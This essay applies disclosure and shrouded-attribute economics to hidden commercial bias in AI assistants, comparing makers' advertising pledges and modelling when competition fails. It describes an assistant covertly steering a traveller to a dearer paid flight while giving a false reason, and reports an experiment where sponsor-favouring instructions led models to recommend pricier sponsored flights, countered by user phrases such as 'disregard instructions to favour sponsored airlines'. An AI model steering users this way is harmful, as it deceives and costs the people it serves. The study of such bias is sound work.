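# Why market competition may fail to discipline hidden commercial bias in AI models

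## What hidden commercial bias is, and why competition is expected to remove it

An AI model has a commercial bias when its answers favour whatever earns money for its maker or a sponsor, at the user's expense. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT for a flight from Boston to Lisbon. Two flights suit her dates, one for $480 and one for $610. The assistant recommends the $610 flight because the airline pays for recommendations, but it gives her another plausible reason, such as a better record of leaving on time. She books the flight and never questions the recommendation.

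This is hidden bias, because nobody told her about the payment and she did not allow for it when she chose an assistant. If she had known, she could have discounted the advice or asked elsewhere. Many economists would expect firms competing for her business to tell her eventually. Whether the firms would do so depends heavily on what she already suspects.

Moving a user towards a particular product is steering, and it needs no false statement. The assistant can put the dearer flight first, describe the cheaper one as "basic", or leave the cheaper one out. Jingyi Qiu and Qiaozhu Mei of the University of Michigan offer a way to put a number on it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

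influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences, c the situation, and π the firm's or sponsor's intervention in the model. The first term is the chance that the assistant recommends x with the intervention, and the second is the chance without it. If the assistant suggests the $610 flight to 20 of every 100 such travellers when nobody pays and to 70 when the airline pays, the influence is 0.5. Influence becomes commercial bias when it leaves the user worse off, which this figure does not measure. Some influence may be welcome, since, as Qiu and Mei point out, people short of time may be glad of a system that brings relevant products to their notice.

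### How money can get into an answer

The airline in the example paid for placement. A maker that instead takes a commission on each sale earns more from expensive flights, or from sellers who pay higher rates, even if no seller asked for special treatment. A maker can also favour its own shop, mail service or cloud business without any money changing hands.

Any of these motives can influence the model through its standing instructions, which it reads before each conversation and users normally don't see. They can also influence it through training, if the maker rewards answers that lead to sales. Bias from training would be harder to find, because there may be no paid sentence or written instruction to uncover. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how users could trust a model to put accuracy first if it was trained or fine-tuned to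 bring in ad revenue. The center was raising a general concern about advertising incentives, not reporting a finding about any product.

Hidden commercial bias does not include labelled advertising beside an answer, which the user can see, knows is paid for and can skip. It also does not include manipulation by outsiders, such as a seller who rewrites a product page so that models will recommend the product. The assistant's maker earns nothing from that and may well be trying to stop it. Qiu and Mei observe that paid influence, self-favouring and outside manipulation can look much alike in the answers but call for different remedies: disclosure for paid influence, antitrust enforcement for self-favouring, and better security against outside manipulation.

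### What the main assistants earn from, and what their makers promise

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells subscriptions, business contracts and metered access for developers. On 9 February 2026 it also began testing ads. When OpenAI announced the ads in January, Fortune (2026) reported that the company still called subscriptions its long-term priority. Advertising has grown fast since then. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), posted on 31 August, put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

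ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and tools. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter" the responses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the separate systems behind this promise. One writes the reply, while the other turns the conversation into search queries, looks up matching ads and has a language model nominate candidates. This separation keeps a fault in the ad service from delaying the answer. If kept, OpenAI's promise would rule out training the model to please advertisers, which separate serving systems alone would not prevent.

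Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, took the opposite approach in February 2026. *Claude is a space to think* commits the company to no ads, no advertiser influence on answers and no third-party product placements that the user did not ask for. Its revenue comes from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and the bedroom, whereas one funded by ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answer, arguing that they reward time spent in the app and that advertising incentives tend to spread once a company has revenue targets. It reserves the right to change course and promises to explain why if it does. Anthropic has also built an advertising campaign on the pledge.

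For the other large services, Qiu and Mei compiled the official positions as of May 2026:

| Service | Commercial feature | What the maker states |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen from the whole conversation | An "ad voice" explains how the ad connects to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Ads above, below and in some markets within the summary | Ads come from existing campaigns, through the existing auction systems |
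| Meta AI | Shopping mode; conversations may shape ads on Meta's other services | No disclosure of paid placement or advertiser ranking in answers |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |

Since May, Google has tested ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. In December 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app, which would use several messages in a chat to match ads to users. Google then gave the listing a less explicit title but left the description unchanged. Shoppers already see ads routinely. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the search-marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts and found ads on roughly 25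 to 30 per cent of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and AI Mode. The figure is preliminary and comes from a company that sells services to marketers.

OpenAI has also changed its advertising rules. At the February launch, it wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that when several advertisers competed, it would show the most relevant one first. Its help page now lists advertisers' bids alongside relevance. In August it began accepting some health and finance advertisers, though still not next to sensitive conversations. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four rule changes since March. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it described in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can go on to chat with an agent that a business sponsors. These changes all concern labelled advertising, and OpenAI has retained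 the promise that ads do not influence answers through every revision.

The promises are narrower than they look. OpenAI's most precise sentence is about advertisers, and Anthropic's is about advertisers and third parties. Read closely, neither covers a maker's preference for its own products, and OpenAI's does not mention commissions. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT's answers "independent and unbiased", and Anthropic writes that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. These broader statements would cover every route to bias, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell when a company had broken them.

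Nobody has publicly demonstrated covert paid bias in a major deployed assistant. Qiu and Mei know of no publicly documented production system that discloses an open auction for placing sponsored content inside the generated text. This offers some reassurance, but a firm that sold hidden placements would be unlikely to document them. Covert paid bias seems both feasible and profitable, since researchers have already proposed such auctions in detail and built models that slip ads into their answers.

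The uncertainty arises partly because advice is what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repairs as a leading example. After a repair, the car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. The traveller to Lisbon is in much the same position. She knows that the flight was fine, but to detect the bias she would need the second term in Qiu and Mei's formula, the answer she would have got had nobody paid, which no user ever sees. She could quickly look up fares on another site, but advice on insomnia or a mortgage may be harder to check. One odd recommendation also proves little, because the bias is an average over many conversations.

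### Why rivals might be expected to clean this up

The case for expecting competition to remove hidden commercial bias starts with how buyers interpret silence. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analysed a salesman who knows the quality of his product and can withhold information about it but cannot lie. It showed that revealing only the good points fails when buyers are wary, because they take silence as a bad sign.

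Suppose many AI assistants have scores for freedom from commercial bias, spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 100 the least biased. Each maker knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Users cannot see the scores, so they pay according to what they expect. If every maker stays silent, users expect the average, 50. A maker with a score of 80 then earns less than it would if users knew its score, so it publishes the proof, as does every other maker above 50. Users now know that the silent makers score between 0 and 50, so they expect 25. Makers above 25 then publish their proof too, the expectation for the rest drops to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst maker is silent and users know what its silence means. Economists call this unraveling, and it happens without a regulator requiring disclosure.

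Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), added a cost of disclosure, such as the fee for an independent audit. The unraveling then stops before it reaches the lowest-scoring makers. If proof costs c, a maker with score q is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when q − c, its earnings after paying for proof, equals q/2, the average score of the silent makers below it, which gives q = 2c. With a cost of 5 points, makers below 10 stay silent and everyone else discloses. A modest cost therefore does limited harm, and users still judge the silent makers correctly on average.

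The 2026 pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI look a little like the start of such a process, and Perplexity has ruled out paid entry to its related products. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of a paid advertising product inside Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat, which may mean only that those assistants had none. A user who reasoned as Milgrom's buyers do would still take a maker's silence about bias as an admission of it. A more serious difference from Milgrom's model is that his salesman cannot lie, whereas a pledge about a credence good is only as believable as the checks behind it. Laws against false advertising give such pledges some credibility, and outside audits would too, but neither comes close to costless proof.

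Carl Shapiro's *Aftermarkets and Consumer Welfare* (1995) makes a version of the argument in which rivals actively inform buyers. He was responding to a dispute over Kodak, which had restricted the supply of spare parts to independent firms that repaired its copiers. In 1992 the US Supreme Court had accepted that buyers might not work out the lifetime cost of service when they bought a machine, and that competition in machines might therefore fail to protect them. Shapiro answered that if overpriced service wastes money, a competing manufacturer can profit from the waste by charging more for the machine and less for the service, and telling buyers that their total bill will be lower.

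The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Suppose an assistant costs $20 per user per month to run. One maker charges a $14 subscription and earns another $6 in hidden commissions, so it breaks even. Its steering costs each user $10 a month in more expensive or worse purchases, which makes the true price $24. A rival that does no steering can charge $22, make $2 on each user and leave that user $2 better off. To win over the first maker's customers, the rival only has to explain this to them.

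The gain arises only because steering costs the user $4 more than it earns the maker. If steering cost users exactly the $6 it earned, the true price of the first assistant would be $20, and an honest rival could not offer a better deal. Shapiro's argument is therefore strongest where hidden bias is wasteful, as when an assistant earns commissions by steering people to products that suit them badly, and weak where the bias only moves money from the user to the maker.

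Both arguments assume that users think about the hidden attribute, or will once somebody mentions it. Milgrom's buyers notice what a seller has left out and assume the worst. An informed user of an AI assistant would likewise expect that companies may pay to influence its answers, and would act on that expectation. A naive user ignores this possibility when choosing an assistant, and so infers nothing from a provider's silence about it.

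Even a modest share of naive users weakens the unraveling. In the earlier example, makers have scores from 0 to 100 and can prove them at no cost. Suppose a share a of users assume that an assistant is perfectly clean if its maker discloses nothing. If makers with scores below q stay silent, each earns 100 from a naive user and q/2, the average score of the silent makers, from an informed one. A maker at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so q = 100a + (1 − a)q/2, which gives q = 200a/(1 + a). With no naive users the threshold is zero, as Milgrom found. It rises to 40 if a quarter of users are naive, and to about 67 if half are, in which case about two thirds of makers disclose nothing.

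Shapiro's rival could in principle fix this by teaching naive users what to look for. Whether that is profitable depends on where those users buy afterwards. In 2006, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson described a market in which they stay with the firm that had been hiding the cost.

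## How competing firms can all hide the same costs

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson begin with an example of two hotels. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests choose a hotel by its room price alone, then each spends another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service. For simplicity, Gabaix and Laibson assume these extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the room price down to $80, where the $100 Hilton collects from each guest just covers its costs. A rival chain called Transparent then offers rooms at $100 with all extras free, and advertises a warning about Hilton's charges.

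Transparent gains nothing, even though the guests believe the warning. A guest who has read it can still stay at Hilton, but bring a mobile phone and take taxis instead of parking a car. If these precautions cost her $10 in money and trouble, her stay comes to $90, compared with $100 at Transparent. She therefore chooses Hilton, though she doesn't buy its extras.

Hilton's extras are a shrouded attribute, a cost or feature that a seller hides even though revealing it would be nearly free. The customer shops for the room, which is the base good, and later pays for the extras, which are add-ons that come with it. Gabaix and Laibson use the term "unshrouding" for a firm revealing such a cost to its own customers or a rival's.

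### The model

The general model has competing firms and three periods, numbered from zero. A share α of customers are naive and the remaining 1 − α are informed.

In period 0, each firm sets a base price p and an add-on price p̂, and decides whether to hide or reveal the add-on price. Revealing it costs the firm nothing, which is the assumption most favorable to disclosure.

In period 1, customers choose a firm. Naive customers compare only base prices. Informed customers also consider add-on prices, and if a firm hides its add-on price, they work out what it will charge. They can also take precautions in this period, at an avoidance cost e, so that they won't need the add-on later. If any firm has revealed its add-on price, a fraction λ of the naive customers notice and from then on behave like informed customers towards every firm.

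In period 2, everyone sees the add-on price, and customers who took no precautions pay it. The price has a ceiling, p̄. Regulation may set it, or the ceiling may be the price at which even a surprised customer would cancel, complain or find a last-minute way out. Precautions cost e, which is less than p̄.

A firm's profit per customer, μ, depends on how readily customers switch. If a firm has 1,000 customers and would gain 100 more by cutting its price by a dollar, it earns 1,000/100, or $10, per customer. μ is zero under perfect competition, where the smallest price cut would win over everybody.

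A firm that hides its add-on price has no reason to charge less than p̄, since nobody will choose it for a low price that nobody can see. Informed customers realise this and take precautions, much as Milgrom's wary buyers assumed the worst of a silent salesman. Only naive customers pay, so the firm earns αp̄ per customer on average. Suppose instead that it reveals the price and sets it at e. Precautions no longer save anyone money, all customers buy the add-on, and the firm earns e from each. Hiding pays better when αp̄ is greater than e, or

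α > e/p̄

Gabaix and Laibson's Proposition 1 states that above this threshold there is an equilibrium in which every firm hides its add-on price: no firm can do better by changing course while the others carry on. Below the threshold there is an equilibrium in which every firm reveals. Competition then hands the add-on income back to customers through a lower base price. If both goods cost nothing to supply, the prices are:

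| | Firms hide (α > e/p̄) | Firms reveal (α < e/p̄) |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | −αp̄ + μ | −e + μ |
| Add-on price | p̄ | e |
| Who buys the add-on | Naive customers only | Everyone |

A negative base price means the firm pays the customer, as a bank might give $50 for opening an account. If the base good costs c to supply, the base price rises by c. The threshold also changes if the add-on costs the firm money to provide. Sarver (2024), in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on the model, gives the threshold as (e − ĉ)/(p̄ − ĉ), where ĉ is that cost. If Hilton's extras cost it $5 instead of nothing, the threshold would fall from one half to one third, and hiding would be easier to sustain.

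Profit per customer is μ in both columns, so firms as a group earn no more by hiding costs than by revealing them. They therefore don't need a secret agreement to hide costs, and thin profit margins don't show that an industry is open with its customers.

### Why nobody moves to the honest hotel

In the opening example every guest was naive until the warning. A mixed population shows where the threshold comes from. With extras at $20 and precautions at $10, e/p̄ is one half. Under perfect competition, hotels that hide their extras would then charge as follows:

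| | 80 per cent naive | 40 per cent naive |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | $84 | $92 |
| Total for a naive guest | $104 | $112 |
| Total for an informed guest, with precautions | $94 | $102 |
| Honest hotel, extras included | $100 | $100 |

When 80 per cent of guests are naive, the $20 they each pay lowers the price of every room by $16. An informed guest gets the room for $84, spends $10 on precautions and is $6 better off than at the honest hotel. To attract her, the honest hotel would have to charge $94 or less for a room that costs $100 to supply. Even free advertising that reached every guest would not help the honest hotel, because guests who learned from it would bring their own phones to a hiding hotel. In Jovanovic's model, by contrast, firms keep quiet only because disclosure costs money.

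When only 40 per cent of guests are naive, the subsidy shrinks to $8. An informed guest would spend $102 at a hiding hotel, so the honest hotel attracts her by charging $100. It can earn more by charging $91.50 for the room and $9.50 for the extras. The $101 total still attracts informed guests, and the room price attracts naive guests because it is below the $92 charged by hiding hotels. The honest hotel then makes a dollar on each guest. Other hotels have to follow, until rooms cost $90 and extras $10 everywhere.

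Gabaix and Laibson call the problem in the first case the curse of debiasing: a firm that teaches customers about a hidden cost makes them less profitable without winning their business. When 80 per cent of guests are naive, a hotel that hides the cost of its extras takes in $104 from a naive guest, for a profit of $4, and $84 from an informed guest, for a loss of $16. Each guest who learns about the extras therefore costs her hotel $20, and no rival wants to serve her for the $84 she now pays.

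Hilton would rather not host informed guests, but it can't tell them apart from other guests at booking. If it raised the room price to $100 to stop losing money on them, its naive guests, who see only the room price, would go to the hotel next door at $84. Hilton accepts the losses because the same low price attracts the guests who pay for parking.

Gabaix and Laibson describe a credit card offer from Chase that worked in a similar way. Chase charged 0 per cent interest on debts that customers moved from other cards. Its fine print let it put repayments towards the balance with the lowest rate first, so new purchases could collect interest at the full rate until the customer had paid off the old debt. An informed customer could get a free loan by moving her debt to Chase and never buying anything with the card. A competitor who explained the trap would have been teaching people how to get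 that free loan.

A firm that educates its customers may also lose them to a product that earns little for any seller. If a mutual fund company explained that picking stocks does not work and that fees largely determine results, its customers would buy index funds, where competition keeps margins low.

### Who pays for the cheap rooms

When 80 per cent of guests are naive, guests spend an average of $102 on a stay that costs $100 to supply. The extra $2 is the money and trouble that informed guests put into avoiding extras the hotel could have provided for nothing. Proposition 2 gives this waste as (1 − α)e, here 0.2 × $10, and the informed customers' advantage over naive ones as p̄ − e, here $10. Compared with a market of honest hotels charging $100, each naive guest loses $4 and each informed guest gains $6. Gabaix and Laibson expect the transfer between customers to matter more than the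 waste.

The waste grows as more customers become informed, as long as firms keep hiding costs. Kosfeld and Schüwer (2011), in *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education*, concluded that educating the public can therefore increase waste and raise the prices other customers pay. Suppose a campaign cuts the naive share of hotel guests from 80 to 60 per cent. The room price rises from $84 to $88 because fewer people are paying for extras. Guests who learned from the campaign now pay $98 instead of $104, but those who already knew pay $98 instead of $94, and those still naive pay $108 instead of $104. The waste doubles to $4 per guest.

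A campaign that cut the naive share of guests to 40 per cent would lead the hotels to reveal their hidden costs. All guests would then pay $100 and the waste would disappear, but guests who already knew about the costs would lose their $94 stays. Education does the most good when it lowers the naive share enough to make hotels reveal these costs, and a regulator who doesn't know the naive share cannot tell in advance whether a campaign will do that.

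So far customers have either bought the add-on or avoided it entirely, but many people would buy less of something overpriced. Proposition 4 covers this case, assuming that a warning reaches every naive customer. An equilibrium with hidden prices exists if the subsidy that informed customers receive from naive ones is at least as large as the loss that the high add-on price causes, measured by how informed customers cut back. In the simple hotel market, the ratio of subsidy to loss is αp̄/e, which is 1.6 with 80 per cent naive guests and 0.8 with 40 per cent. Gabaix and Laibson suggest estimating this ratio in different markets to see whether firms hide more where it is high. The condition also applies to each hidden attribute separately, so a firm may advertise one fee and hide another.

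### Charges that nobody can avoid

As long as the avoidance cost e is below p̄, increasing it raises the threshold e/p̄ and makes hiding harder. Gabaix and Laibson discuss unavoidable charges, where e exceeds p̄, in a footnote. In that case, if some customers would stay naive even after a warning, the only equilibrium has hidden prices, with the add-on at p̄ and the base price at −p̄ + μ.

If Hilton's $20 is a compulsory fee, informed guests pay it too, so the room costs $80 and every guest spends $100. Nothing is wasted, and informed guests no longer get a cheap room at naive guests' expense. But an honest hotel still can't offer a better deal, because its total is also $100, and naive guests who missed its warning would see only a higher room price. The footnote gives a stronger reason for these prices than for hotels' silence about the fee. A hotel that revealed the fee without changing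 either price would earn exactly as much as before, so even a tiny cost of revealing it would make silence the better choice.

Competing firms can all keep a charge hidden only if it simply transfers money from customers to the firm. *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018) shows that when a firm has to spend money to exploit its customers, Shapiro's argument holds and an honest rival can win them.

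Gabaix and Laibson therefore disagree with Shapiro mainly about markets where customers who know of the hidden cost can easily avoid it and still keep the product. In the earlier example, an AI assistant earned $6 a month in commissions by costing each user $10. An honest rival could win if users had no way to protect themselves. But if they could keep the subsidised assistant and easily avoid its steering, many would have little reason to leave.

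### How hidden fees fade and return

Naive guests eventually get a bill, and some will remember it. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to customers who face the same add-on repeatedly, as the holder of a bank account might every month. A naive customer buys the add-on T_MM times, then learns, and makes the remaining T_MS decisions as an informed customer would. Someone who was informed from the start faces the decision T_S times. Firms set their prices once, for the whole relationship. Proposition 3 states that an equilibrium with hidden prices exists when

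α > (e/p̄) × max(T_S, T_MM + T_MS)/T_MM

Suppose a firm hides a charge of $20 a month that customers can avoid for $10 a month, and customers stay for a year. If naive customers never learn about the charge, hiding it is profitable only when they make up more than half of all customers. If they learn after nine months, that threshold rises to two thirds. If they learn after six, it reaches one, and hiding the charge is unprofitable however many customers are naive. With these figures, a firm can profit from hiding the charge only if its naive customers pay it for more than half of the time they stay.

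Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they have held an account. They still don't expect hidden fees to disappear, because new naive customers keep arriving and people forget, especially when the sums are small. They think the most important reason is that firms keep finding new ways to hide costs. Each fee has a life cycle, an idea they credit to the economist Douglas Bernheim. A new fee starts out hidden and expensive, its price falls as customers catch on, and by then firms have introduced others.

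The first half of this cycle follows from the model once the share of naive customers declines. The second half is a conjecture, since the equations don't produce new fees. Customers also have to find out what happened before they can learn from it. A hotel guest who sees $20 for parking on her bill knows what to avoid next time, but a traveller whose assistant steered her to a more expensive flight to Lisbon gets no bill showing the extra amount she paid.

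### How far one firm's warning reaches

Above the threshold, hiding is always an equilibrium, but revealing can be one too. When every firm reveals its add-on prices, only (1 − λ)α of customers remain naive. If that share is below e/p̄, no firm gains by going back to high add-on prices, so revealing is also an equilibrium. If 80 per cent of guests start out naive, this requires warnings to reach more than three eighths of them. The same hotels could then charge either $84 plus a hidden $20 or $90 plus a disclosed $10.

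Warnings may reach far fewer people than that. Kosfeld and Schüwer cite an investment experiment by Choi, Laibson and Madrian in which more than 80 per cent of participants did not account for fund fees even when the fees were clearly visible. If hotel guests were as inattentive, at least 64 per cent would still be naive after the warning, and the open market could not last.

Publishing a price may therefore do little. Gabaix and Laibson describe a variant of the model in which everyone can see every price at no cost, but naive customers don't think about the add-on. Proposition 1 still holds unchanged in this variant. A firm effectively reveals a cost only when it gets customers to take that cost into account, and a line on a help page may never do that.

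In the original model, a warning from one firm informs as many customers as warnings from ten. *Consumer Myopia, Competition and the Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information* (Wenzel, 2014) assumes instead that each additional warning reaches some people the others missed. Suppose every hotel's warning reaches a fifth of the naive guests, independently of the others. If 80 per cent of guests start out naive, one warning reduces that share to 64 per cent and three reduce it to 41 per cent. An open market can therefore last with four hotels, because the other three have educated enough of each hotel's potential guests, but it cannot last with two.

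Hiding remains possible in both markets, but Wenzel argues that it becomes the riskier choice as the number of firms grows. In the four-hotel market, a hotel that reveals makes $10 per guest from the extras whatever the other hotels do. A hotel that hides makes $16 if all the others hide too, and about $8 if they all reveal.

In the laboratory experiment in *Shrouding Add‐On Information* (Normann and Wenzel, 2019), participants playing firms often hid the add-on in markets of two, but not in markets of four, and repeated play did not make them hide more. This is encouraging for markets with several strong rivals. However, the experiment tested which outcome people settle on when hiding and disclosure are both equilibria, so it doesn't show whether four firms would disclose if hiding were the only equilibrium.

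Firms have more reason to keep hiding costs when warning customers is expensive. Gabaix and Laibson find that if a warning has a fixed cost C, firms can all keep hiding costs when αp̄ + kC is greater than e. The multiplier k is 1 under perfect competition and approaches the number of firms when customers rarely switch, because each firm must then recover the whole cost from its own share of the market. If 40 per cent of guests are naive, hotels would reveal their hidden charges if doing so were free. A campaign costing $3 for every guest in the market would be enough to stop perfectly competitive hotels from doing so, while 50 cents per guest would be enough with five hotels whose guests hardly ever switch.

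The assumption that a warning makes customers wary of every firm is harder to judge, because it could be wrong in either direction. A guest who reads that Transparent's extras are free may not consider what Hilton charges for extras, so she compares Transparent's $100 with Hilton's $84 and books at Hilton. Heidhues and Kőszegi also discuss markets where one firm's confusing prices can keep customers naive, however clear the other firms' prices are. In 2018 they knew of no research on which kind of market is common, or where.

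However, a guest might learn that Hilton will cost her $104 without learning how to avoid the extras. She would save $4 by moving to the honest hotel. The model excludes this case by assuming that everyone who knows about the charge can avoid it for the same $10. In practice, avoiding it is harder for some guests, such as those who have to bring a car and need parking. With rooms at $84, any educated guest whose precautions would cost more than $16 prefers the honest hotel at $100. A rival that could aim its warnings at such guests might profit from the campaign. The curse of debiasing is therefore weakest where avoiding the hidden cost takes skill or effort that many customers lack.

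### When firms differ, or know their customers

The firms in the model are identical. *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage* (Dahremöller, 2013) found that when firms differ in how much they earn from add-ons, one may gain by revealing the hidden costs, because this hurts its rivals more. *Partial shrouding in asymmetric markets* (Wenzel, 2015) found that the market can split, with low add-on cost firms revealing their prices and high-cost firms hiding theirs. A rival that makes money differently is therefore more likely to expose hidden costs than one that depends on the same hidden income.

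The firms also cannot tell naive customers from informed ones. Kosfeld and Schüwer's model lets them guess, as a bank might from a customer's education or job. If hotels guessed correctly 70 per cent of the time for both groups, they would reveal the price of extras to everybody when fewer than 30 per cent of guests were naive and hide it from everybody when more than 70 per cent were. In between, they would advertise extras at $10 to guests they thought were informed and hide a $20 price from the rest. This reduces waste compared with hiding the price from everyone, but informed guests, who are best able to spot the high price, would be less likely than naive guests to encounter it.

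Customer records can also turn hidden fees into lasting profit. In the original model, competition returns the money to customers through a lower base price. In Johnen's *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (2019), firms compete twice for the same customers. After the first round, each firm knows which of its own customers paid the hidden fee, and its rivals do not. It offers the naive customers a lower visible price to keep them and gives the informed ones no discount. A rival that undercuts it therefore risks attracting mainly informed customers, who bring in little profit. As a result, firms compete less hard, even though they sell the same product.

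In Johnen's model, firms also compete less aggressively in the first round, so that every rival has enough customers to profit from keeping the fees hidden. A firm that entered the second round without customers would have no hidden income to protect, so it would reveal the fees to win some, reducing the other firms' profits. The ability to expose hidden fees therefore raises prices. This result requires naive customers to learn nothing by themselves between the two rounds. Johnen defends that assumption with evidence that people repeatedly pay fees they are unaware of.

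Finally, Gabaix and Laibson assume that a firm can commit to its add-on price when it sells the base good. A hotel that advertises extras at $10 has to honour that price. If it could raise the price to $20 after guests had checked in, informed guests would expect the increase and take precautions despite the advertisement. Revealing a low price would then earn the hotel nothing extra from informed guests and would alert some naive ones, so hiding the price would pay at any share of naive customers. Dropping the commitment assumption would therefore strengthen the result that firms can profit from hiding add-on prices.

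## From hidden prices to biased advice

Gabaix and Laibson's argument about hotels, banks and printers carries over to AI assistants if the assistant takes the place of the hotel room and steering takes the place of the parking charge. The version below is a new adaptation, not a published result, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real assistant's earnings.

Suppose an assistant costs its maker c per user per month to run. Steering earns the maker r from each naive user and costs that user L, through higher prices or products that suit her less well. An informed user expects the steering and can escape it at an avoidance cost e, for instance by checking suggestions on another site. A share α of users are naive. If competition leaves makers no profit, the visible price p and the average commission αr together just cover c, so

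p = c − αr

Let c be $10, r $8, L $12 and e $2, with 90 per cent of users naive. The monthly costs are then:

| | Biased assistant | Unbiased assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $2.80 | $10 |
| Total for an informed user | $4.80 | $10 |
| Total for a naive user | $14.80 | $10 |

An informed user pays c − αr + e with the biased assistant and c with the unbiased one. She therefore stays with the biased assistant when

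αr > e

This is the counterpart of the hotel condition. L does not appear in it because the users who know about the loss also know how to escape it. Whether steering costs naive users $12 or $120 a month, an informed user would still save $5.20 by staying.

A warning from the unbiased rival would therefore fail as the honest hotel's did. A naive user who believed it would cut her monthly cost from $14.80 to $10 by switching, but she would cut it to $4.80 by staying with the biased model and taking precautions, at least until its maker raised the price.

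Human advisers have long used similar pricing. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) models brokers who recommend financial products. When all customers believe the advice is impartial, brokers charge nothing for it and earn commissions from product providers, who recover the money through higher prices. But if customers are wary, a commission can give the broker a reason to find out whether an unusual product suits them, and the advice may improve overall despite the bias.

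### When too few users are naive

If only 20 per cent of users are naive, αr is $1.60, which is less than e. The biased assistant would have to charge $8.40, and an informed user would pay $10.40 in all, so she would choose the unbiased assistant at $10. Naive users would still choose the biased assistant because they compare only the listed prices, $8.40 and $10.

As informed users leave the biased assistant, naive users make up more of its customers and its price falls. Once naive users are a quarter of its customers, its price is $8 and informed users pay $10 with either assistant, so they stop leaving. Out of 100 users, the unbiased assistant ends up with 20, all informed. The biased one keeps the other 80, and its naive users bear costs of $20 each.

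An honest hotel could undercut its rivals because it still earned money from parking, but an unbiased assistant has given up its commissions and needs other income, such as labelled advertising, to match the biased assistant's visible price. In this version of the model, an unbiased rival can therefore survive without driving the bias out of the market.

### When users cannot protect themselves

Suppose instead that no precaution works, or that every precaution costs more than L. Informed users then yield commissions too, so the price falls to c − r, or $2. Everyone really pays c − r + L, which is $14. An informed user leaves for the unbiased assistant only when

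L > r

In the example, she leaves and saves $4. If steering cost her only $5, she would stay even though she knew about it, because the $8 of commissions would lower her subscription price by more than $5.

Shapiro's argument about copier repairs holds in this market: a user who believes a rival's warning can gain only by moving.

In both markets, steering earns the maker $8 and costs the user $12. Competition fails to remove it when users can avoid it for $2, but can remove it when they have no way to avoid it. A cheap way to avoid bias can therefore protect that bias from competition, because it lets the best-informed users get the low price that everyone else's losses fund.

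Even an imperfect precaution can keep informed users with the biased assistant. Suppose it costs $2 and blocks three quarters of the steering, reducing the user's loss and the maker's income from steering her by three quarters. The subscription is then $2.60 and an informed user's total cost is $7.60, so she stays. If the precaution blocks only half of the steering, her total cost is $10.40 and she leaves. With these numbers, it has to block a little over half of the steering for informed users to stay.

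### How cheap self-defence might be

The best direct evidence on e comes from an experiment with flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reproduced earlier work by Wu and colleagues using ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model acted as a booking site's assistant, with instructions that favoured three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model was shown a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another flight on a similar schedule at $500 to $700.

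When the user took no precaution, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0 per cent. Maier and colleagues then added one of several short requests to the user's message, each at most thirty tokens (words or word fragments) long.

| What the user adds, in brief | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
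| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Each model went through 100 trials per request. With the table request, IBM's small granite-4.0-micro still chose the sponsored flight in 8 per cent of trials, and every other model did so in at most 1 per cent. GPT-4o classified the answers. When two other models classified them instead, the starting rate for the open models was much higher, at 65 and 71 per cent, but the rate after the table request was below 2 per cent with all three.

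If a user asks twenty shopping questions a month and would pay ten cents to avoid writing such a request each time, e is $2, as in the example. For a choice like this one, the avoidance cost could well be low enough that informed users stay with a biased assistant.

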